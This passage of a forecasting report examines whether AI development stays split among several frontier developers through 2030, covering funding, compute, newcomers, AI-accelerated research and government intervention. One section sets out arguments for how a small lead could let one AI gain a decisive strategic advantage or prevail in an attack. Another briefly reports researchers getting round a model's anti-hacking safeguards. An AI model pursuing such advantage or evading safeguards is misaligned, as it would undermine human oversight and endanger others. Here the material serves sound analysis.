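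An acquisition reduces the count in the three-developer test only if the buyer is also a frontier developer. If Google bought Anthropic and competition authorities allowed it, there would be one fewer frontier developer. A purchase by Amazon wouldn't change the number unless Amazon's own models had reached the frontier by then.

A crash could also cause the field to fail the test without any developer going bankrupt. Suppose the third developer is four months behind when everyone stops training. A year later it is 16 months behind by the test's definition, although the difference in capability hasn't changed. A follower should find it easier to catch a leader that has stopped training, but it would still have to pay for at least one more good model.

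Anthropic, with about $237 billion after its flotation, and Google could survive a year or two without new investors. OpenAI is the most exposed of the three. A reasonable guess is a 20% chance that it falls more than six months behind for lack of money at some year-end before 2031, and an even chance that Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer is then close enough to replace it. That makes a 10% chance of failing the three-developer test for this reason, or about 2.6% a year over four years. This 2.6% shouldn't be added to the 8% starting hazard from other industries, which already includes firms that ran out of money.

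### Mergers without a merger

Large technology companies have taken over AI start-ups without buying them. In 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to license technology from Inflection, which was then building its own large models, and hired its chief executive. Google made a similar $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, and Amazon hired much of Adept's staff. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) describes these as hiring-and-licensing deals designed to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and predicts that a loss of confidence in AI will lead to more of them.

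These deals removed several companies that might have reached the frontier, but none that was already near it. Manifold has a market on whether two top developers will merge by the end of 2027, but a struggling developer is more likely to lose its best people through a deal like these than to sign a formal merger, and it would keep its name even if its models fell behind.

SpaceX's merger with xAI was meant to strengthen xAI as a competitor, but it can also weaken it. The merger gave xAI access to far more capital, but SpaceX's shareholders want a return on its data centres, and xAI's rivals will pay well to use them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX over terms that extend into 2029. The payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month, equivalent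 to 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. A developer that can earn this much by renting out its data centres has less reason to keep losing money on its own models.

### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI measured each developer's computing power at the end of 2025 in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic at least one million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned four to five million, more than any other company, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly under half of them. Meta owned about 2.3 million but needed many of them for advertising and recommendation systems. Together, these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

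The differences are too small to separate the leaders. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the formula in the previous section gives OpenAI a lead of about five months over xAI. xAI was more than six months behind at the time, so it must have had other problems as well.

While so much compute belongs to others, one frontier developer can expand without taking chips from another, but that may not last. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year while the world's total has tripled. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the total, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Towards 2030, then, a developer with more money could outbid the others for compute when there is none to spare, and the third-placed developer would be affected first.

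Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports Wheeler's estimate that three companies hold two-thirds of it. Some of these owners compete with the developers that rent from them. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and a supplier that wanted to hold it back could offer worse terms or give it new chips last. Anthropic reduces this risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD interchangeably, which a small developer can't do. According to FutureSearch's study of new companies, the start-up Reflection AI rents its computing from SpaceX under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

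Developers have little choice of supplier further up the supply chain. Akimitsu finds an HHI of 1,410 for cloud computing but 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, where one firm does close to 90% of the work. A rise in packaging prices would have little effect, because packaging is a small part of the cost of an AI system. Losing the supply would do far more damage, but it would affect every American developer at once, so it is more likely to slow the whole frontier than to leave one company alone on it. Google would fare best because it already owns the most chips.

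### Can newcomers replace the losers?

FutureSearch forecasts when each of six well-funded start-ups will first have a frontier model, which it defines as one in the top five. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes the probability rises evenly from the 10th percentile, the early end of each range, to the median.

| Company | Median date | Early end of range | Implied chance by end of 2030 |
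|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 | 45% |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 | 40% |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 | 40% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 | 15% |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 | 15% |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 | 10% |

These forecasts imply that at least one of the six start-ups will probably succeed in time, even though every median is after 2030 and FutureSearch is scornful about their prospects. The chance would be nearly 90% if their outcomes were independent and about 45% if they all succeeded or failed together. It is probably nearer the lower figure, because all six need investors to stay enthusiastic and the leaders not to extend their lead.

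That still overstates how much they can help. The fifth-place developer may be well over six months behind the leader, and a start-up that arrives in 2030 can't reverse a test failure in 2028. The median forecast is that Safe Superintelligence, the best-funded of the six, will have raised $12.5 billion by the end of 2028. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

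Forecasters on Metaculus were a little more hopeful about new companies. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) counts labs that reach the frontier within two years of their founding. In November 2025 its 24 forecasters gave a 49% chance to none or one, 36% to two or three, and about 15% to four or more. The lowest answer combines "none" and "one", although one new lab could make the difference between failing and passing a test that requires three developers.

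New developers have come close to the frontier before. xAI and DeepSeek both started in 2023, and both were within six months of the best model at the end of 2024. By the end of 2025, both were more than six months behind.

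## Whether AI-accelerated research would let one developer pull away

Even a well-funded developer could fall far behind if the leader's AI began doing most of its research. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Companies loosely call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that nobody has reached that point yet. "Research feedback" also covers the partial version, already under way, in which AI makes human researchers faster.

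### Thirty months ahead, three months behind

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its only rival, the follower, when its AI reaches a level that makes its research ten times faster. The follower reaches the same level three months later and gets the same speed-up. The table shows progress beyond that level, measured in months of research at the old pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap at the old pace | Months behind |
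|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 3 |

The gap in progress grows tenfold, but the last column stays the same because the follower is always three months behind the leader. At 14 ECI points a year, the gap grows from 3.5 points to 35, nearly the distance between o1-mini, from September 2024, and the best public models of late November 2026. Few customers would consider models that far apart to be rivals, yet the two developers would pass the two-developer test every year.

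A limit stated in points would detect this. Six months of progress at the old pace is seven points, and the follower in the example is more than seven points behind within about ten days.

For the lag in months to grow, the follower has to cover the same ground more slowly than the leader did. Each month, the lag changes by

1 − (follower's speed now ÷ leader's speed when it was at the follower's present level)

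so a follower that gets only a fivefold speed-up from the same level of AI loses half a month every month. If it starts three months behind, it fails a six-month limit half a year after its own speed-up begins.

Faster progress can shorten the lag. A follower with the leader's methods and a third of its compute is about six months behind if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about three months behind if it grows a hundredfold. Rapid acceleration alone is therefore not enough to fail the tests. The leader also has to get something from its AI that followers can't get when they reach the same level.

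### How a small lead could become decisive

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a lead could be decisive even in a slow takeoff, where AI transforms the world over years rather than days. Many people found a slow takeoff reassuring because rivals would have time to keep up. Kokotajlo argues that the value of a lead depends on how much technology changes during it. If innovation runs ten times faster, a three-year lead is worth 30 years at the old pace, and a military with weapons 30 years more advanced than its opponent's has an enormous advantage.

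Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model gives a related result. They define takeoff as the period between an AI's creation and the point at which it can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. If takeoff lasts a time T for both AIs, the second AI is created a time L after the first, an attack takes A and a defence takes D, then the first AI prevails when T + A < L + T + D. T cancels out, so a slow takeoff doesn't protect the second AI. The time an attack takes matters a great deal. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the first AI almost certainly prevails. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, its chance drops to about 0.3%.

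Researchers at Forethought, a British research organisation, have studied whether software alone could drive such an acceleration. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), focus on a quantity r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and each doubling of efficiency takes

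2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer and the acceleration fizzles out. Eth and Davidson thought that r could well be above 1, but the evidence comes from a few areas of computing and is uncertain.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and only a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. The tenfold speed-up in the table is therefore close to their extreme case.

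Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) extends the argument from research to economic power. If everyone grows at the same constant rate, a leader with a fixed head start stays the same multiple of the follower's size. But if the growth rate itself rises over time, the multiple rises too, even if the leader never attacks or obstructs anyone. For example, suppose size is 1/(time left before some date), which grows faster as the date approaches, and the follower is three months behind on the same curve. When the leader has 30 months left, it is 1.1 times as large as the follower. With three months left it is twice as large, and with nine days left, 11 times.

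Real growth would hit limits before then. A developer would also have to turn its software lead into chips, factories or weapons before it had power over a rival. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI complain that people who predict AI-driven technological leaps often consider how capable the AI will be but not how hard the technologies are to build. Their point is a stronger argument against world domination than against a runaway lead on benchmarks, which requires no facilities beyond the data centres a developer already uses.

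### What could keep followers close

Agents can write code in minutes, but testing an idea may mean training a model for days on thousands of chips. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If f is one half, the result stays below two however large s becomes. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Kwa, a researcher at METR, reasons that code output couldn't even double if half of researchers' time went on other work and that work were a strict bottleneck. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that the bottleneck isn't strict, or that much of the extra code adds little. Kwa's colleagues disagree about how much can be inferred from this.

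In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and compute to matter more as other limits disappear. One episode in the report supports the second point. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers had plenty of other uses for the chips, and other models took up about 85% of the freed compute.

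A compute bottleneck slows the leader, but it doesn't help every follower. In October the median OpenAI researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but a developer with little compute can't run nearly as many agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have fairly similar amounts of compute, so the bottleneck probably helps keep those three close in capability while leaving Chinese developers further behind.

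Rivals are automating their research too. In mid-2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* judged that Anthropic had held an especially strong lead in the coding tools that speed up AI research, but that OpenAI had stayed close behind and was catching up. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) lists start-ups built around self-improvement, including Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Scientists and founders from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other developers have signed a joint statement, which Clark reproduces, saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The range of signatories suggests that more than one company has the necessary methods.

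Followers can also buy the leader's coding agents, but only after the leader releases them. As The Rundown AI points out, a frontier developer can use its models in-house first. If those models double the pace of research, a two-month delay before release allows the leader to make four months of progress at the old pace. If they make research ten times as fast, the same delay allows 20 months of progress.

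Leaks limit how many months a follower lags behind the leader, but they do much less to limit the gap in capability. Suppose every important idea reaches rivals within four months, because staff leave or rivals see what works. A follower with enough compute then stays roughly four months behind, plus the time it needs to train a model, whether research is running at the old pace or ten times faster. At the faster pace, the leader makes more progress in those months, so the same lag means a larger gap in capability.

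That protection could weaken. Hassabis said in a January interview that commercial pressure was stopping companies from sharing research as openly as before (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). But researchers still move between developers. Axios reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

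Progress at the frontier has already sped up once. The pace of 14 ECI points a year since September 2024 came with reasoning models, and Epoch AI estimates that models without such reasoning improved by only six points a year. OpenAI started the acceleration with o1, but several rivals were close behind by the end of 2024. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because customers could see that o1 worked, whereas a company can keep a faster research method secret.

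Diminishing returns could also stop the loop before anyone gets far ahead, as they would if r were below 1. Agents still have weaknesses as researchers. In July 2026, Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game repeatedly and saw little evidence that they learned from experience. Agents may also be improving fastest at work that is easy to check. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration after 2024 might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify, and choosing what to research is one of those tasks.

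### What developers measured in 2026

All three leading American developers published evidence in the autumn, and each compared its recent progress with an earlier trend.

| Developer | Measure | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own version of the ECI, since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| OpenAI | Its own version of the ECI, since August 2025, against Epoch AI's long-run trend | 1.2 |
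| Google | 92 internal tests, since April 2026 | 1.3, not statistically significant |

Anthropic's figure comes from the most thorough study. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or three. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

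The estimate depends heavily on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

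Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). If he is right, rivals could use the same methods, but Anthropic is trying to keep them from learning what those methods are.

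Anthropic's statements had been more cautious. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

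A month after that August report, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. No area had reached AL5.

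Employees give much larger numbers. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such answers are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and its own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. If the 12 is right and research as a whole runs twice as fast, the formula for partial automation implies that AI is speeding up about 55% of the work. Making that part instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only from 2 to 2.2 times, so a much larger speedup would have to come from automating the rest.

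OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how often coding agents succeed at researchers' tasks. An AI classifier reviews researchers' sessions with the agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, reports that agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

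Success also varies widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching one. They completed 29% of the tasks that involved building the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. This last gap is serious because those environments are among the most valuable ingredients of a modern model.

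The same article describes a survey that asked 101 OpenAI research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median respondent would give up as much as 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If a team with the agents works as well on 70% of its compute, the agents are equivalent to having about 1.4 times the compute. The staffing answer implies about 1.7 times the staff. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but the implied multipliers are much closer to the measured speed-ups than to a factor of 12.

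People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited humans with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

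Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The finding rests partly on a survey of 12 senior staff, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Between April and September, the share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% to 11.9%. The company's capability index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but six months of data are too few to rule out either chance or a real effect of that size.

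At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was behind the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* adds that he linked it to Google regaining ground on its rivals. Neither account includes a measurement, and a chief executive competing with other developers has reasons to sound confident. Still, his claim is compatible with the October report if a modest acceleration became stronger after that report.

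By late October 2026, Google had the top model on Artificial Analysis's index. Early that year, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* had ranked Google only third for research automation and predicted that the best feedback loop would be decisive. If the differences in the table were real and lasted, Google would instead fall further behind. A follower with a speed-up of 1.3 loses about a third of a month each month to a leader with 1.9, so a three-month lag would reach six months in under ten months.

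Public ECI scores support the same conclusion. From early June to late November, the best score rose at about 25 points a year, yet Anthropic and OpenAI had equal top scores at the end of that period. This evidence covers only half a year, and METR's estimate depends partly on unreleased Anthropic models that the public scores don't include.

### What forecasters expect

Insiders expect more acceleration soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. iXBT reports that specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, interviewed for an October report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to 12 months. After METR's study, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by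 the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes this projection and largely agrees with it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outside the companies, opinions differ more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

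These forecasts are about different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. AI could match the best researchers, as Patel expects, and still be slowed by limited compute. Erdil's 20% covers about 25 months. If the monthly risk stayed the same, the probability would reach roughly 35% by the end of 2030, though a median of 2040 suggests that Erdil wouldn't assume a constant risk for that long.

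The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and experienced forecasters. It asked about AI research in November and December 2025, and its published highlights include forecasts of related measures but no probability of rapid acceleration. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, but GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

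METR's result surprised people in the same direction. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher known for detailed forecasts of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These misses are a reason to lean somewhat towards the earlier dates. They are much weaker evidence about whether progress will speed up fivefold or tenfold, which nobody has yet observed.

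### From acceleration to a lone leader

Rapid acceleration would not necessarily leave one developer alone at the frontier, so the two chances need separate estimates. Acceleration counts as rapid here if the frontier gains at least five years of progress at the 2024–25 pace, or about 70 ECI points, within some 12-month period before the end of 2030. The chance that AI fully automates AI research early enough for this is perhaps 65%. Going by Davidson and Houlden's figures, the chance that full automation would then bring a fivefold speed-up is a little over 40%. Multiplying the two gives 28%. Growing supplies of chips could add to the speed-up, and partial automation might be enough, so 40% is a reasonable overall estimate. Someone who shares Erdil's view might say 25%, and many people inside the companies would say well over 60%.

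The second step depends on who the followers are:

| Given rapid acceleration | Chance at some year-end | Overall chance by the end of 2030 | Equivalent annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three developers within six months | 25% | 10% | 2.6% |
| Only one developer within six months | 15% | 6% | 1.5% |
| No second country within twelve months | 40% | 16% | 4.3% |

The conditional chances are judgements. The figures for developers are low because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similar compute, are all automating their research and keep learning from one another. The figure for countries is higher because Chinese developers have less compute, start further behind and lose a source of training data whenever the leaders withhold a model. Someone who expects fast, secret research could double all three figures, and someone who expects ideas to keep leaking within a few months could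 halve them.

Most of this risk, unlike the risk of running out of money, is not included in the 8% starting estimate, because the industries used to make that estimate had no comparable feedback loop.

The danger looks much larger when the gap is measured in capability rather than time. At five times the old pace, a rival only five weeks behind trails by about six months of progress at the old pace, or about seven points. If research accelerates rapidly, there is perhaps a one-half chance that no rival is within seven points of the leader at some year-end, which makes 20% overall. In most of those cases, the runner-up would still be less than six months behind, so the outcome would pass the two-developer test.

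## How governments could reduce or preserve the number of rivals

Even if several developers have the money and technology to keep competing, a government can end their rivalry by closing a developer, merging several or cutting off their chips. It can also preserve rivals through subsidies or antitrust law. The table gives rough judgements of how likely each route is to make a test fail at one or more year-ends through 2030.

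| Route | Three-developer test | Two-developer test | Two-country test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release controls | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Merged national project | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Shared slowdown | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Chip and rental controls | 1% | Under 1% | 20% |
| US-China conflict | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Binding treaty | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The risks overlap with one another and with those from lack of money and faster research, so they can't simply be added.

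### Release controls and licensing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to build a framework under which developers could voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and told Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

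The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations.

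By then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval too. Lee (2026) concluded from this in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that Washington wasn't singling out Anthropic. The Center for American Progress also calls the arrangement de facto licensing, "voluntary" in name only. Developers can't easily plan around it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Heath (2026) objects in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

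A review that delays every American developer equally doesn't change the gaps between them, but unequal treatment could cause the three-developer test to fail. For example, a developer four months behind would fail the test if officials held its next model for three months longer than the leader's. The government has already shown some hostility towards one company. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the litigation continues. But Fable 5 was offline for only 19 days, and GPT-5.6 went from restricted preview to general release in about two weeks, both well short of three months. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict an initial release on safety grounds by 2030, but a restriction would affect the test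 only if it were long and applied to one developer.

Release controls make Chinese developers look closer to the frontier, because Washington can't recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls work only at certain chokepoints after publication. Strict licensing of weights could also conflict with US free-speech law. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless.

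### A merged national project

If the US government took charge of what Anthropic and OpenAI train, they would count as one developer under the tests. It did something similar with the country's railways, which it ran as a single system from the end of 1917 until it handed them back in 1920. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills, but the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. A president who wanted to merge AI developers would therefore probably need either a new law or the companies' consent.

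No plan for such a merger is public, although in 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government project. The usual argument for a merger is that the United States could otherwise lose the race to China. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI scientist Alex Zhao compares the race to the Manhattan Project and warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. But the American military can already buy from several competing developers, and a merger would give it less choice. A 4% chance that at least two of the three leaders come under common government control by the end of 2030 seems reasonable.

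Such a project would also widen its lead over everyone outside it. By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had computing power equivalent to about 4.7 million H100 chips, more than twice as much as the largest of them had alone. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, pooling it all would add four to five months to the lead. The average Chinese lag would then grow from seven months to 11 or 12, close to the two-country limit. Meta and xAI would probably miss the six-month limit as well.

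The tests might still not show a failure, because a government project would very likely keep its best models secret. The public scores would then compare only the older models that companies could still sell. The table therefore gives the two-developer and two-country tests only an even chance of failing if a project goes ahead.

### Slowing down together

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). Companies don't slow down on their own because of the prisoner's dilemma that Axios refers to in its headline. Each might prefer that everyone go slower, but any company that slows down alone loses ground.

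In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei concedes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

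Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay, though neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Their companies didn't visibly slow down. IBTimes Australia reports that on 7 October Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT.

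Anthropic has since gone further. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. It also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research that advances capabilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days whenever a new model is significantly more powerful than earlier ones. OpenAI responded by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improve. It didn't explain what role governments would have.

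Trump has rejected a slowdown. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh notes, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. A shared slowdown strong enough to affect the tests has perhaps a 10% chance of starting in time.

### Is a shared slowdown a cartel?

The AI industry wants an antitrust exemption, and critics were quick to point out who was asking for it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and argues against entrusting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, with so much power. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg told developers to police themselves without a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption "a ruse".

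The economic argument is that regulation can raise rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains that a rule Anthropic already follows costs it nothing extra when the state imposes it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that large companies can afford compliance and newcomers often can't. It also suggests that the motive may be financial, because developers that are losing money could cut their spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. It cites the National Recovery Administration, which let American industries coordinate during the Depression, as a historical parallel.

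The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, doubts the charge of regulatory capture. Industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is happening in public, and most people are wary of the companies.

Another reply is that followers catch up if only the leaders slow down. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leaders and both have been progressing at the same steady pace. The table shows where they stand eight months after one or both drop to half speed.

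| Who slows down | Months behind | Gap at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 months |
| The leader | 0 | 0 months |
| Both | 8 | 4 months |
| The follower | 8 | 8 months |

The critics fear the outcome in the last row, in which heavy rules hold back smaller firms while the leader moves on. Amodei's waiting period should work more like the second row. It applies to models that are much more powerful than earlier ones, so a company that only matches what the leader already has shouldn't need to wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of two to three months could use up most of a leader's advantage. The cost of evaluators, audits and risk assessments, however, could fall on every developer that approaches the frontier.

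As in a funding crash, a slowdown that affects all developers equally can push the follower past the six-month limit even if the capability gap stays the same. If the third developer is four months behind, any lasting, shared cut in speed of more than a third would put it more than six months behind. This accounts for most of the 3% in the first table.

A cartel would probably make it more likely that the three-developer test is passed. Its members would remain separate companies, spend less and have less reason to fear bankruptcy, which would particularly help OpenAI. But it would hurt newcomers and customers. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the worry that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as many others are trying to catch up. A pass should therefore not reassure anyone who cares about prices or new entrants.

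### Would China catch up?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would be less likely to keep going and eventually take the lead than many people assume, because they depend on having someone to follow. It uses the cycling term "drafting" for what they gain by staying close behind: distillation, methods that others have already proved, and training data that gets cheaper after a few months.

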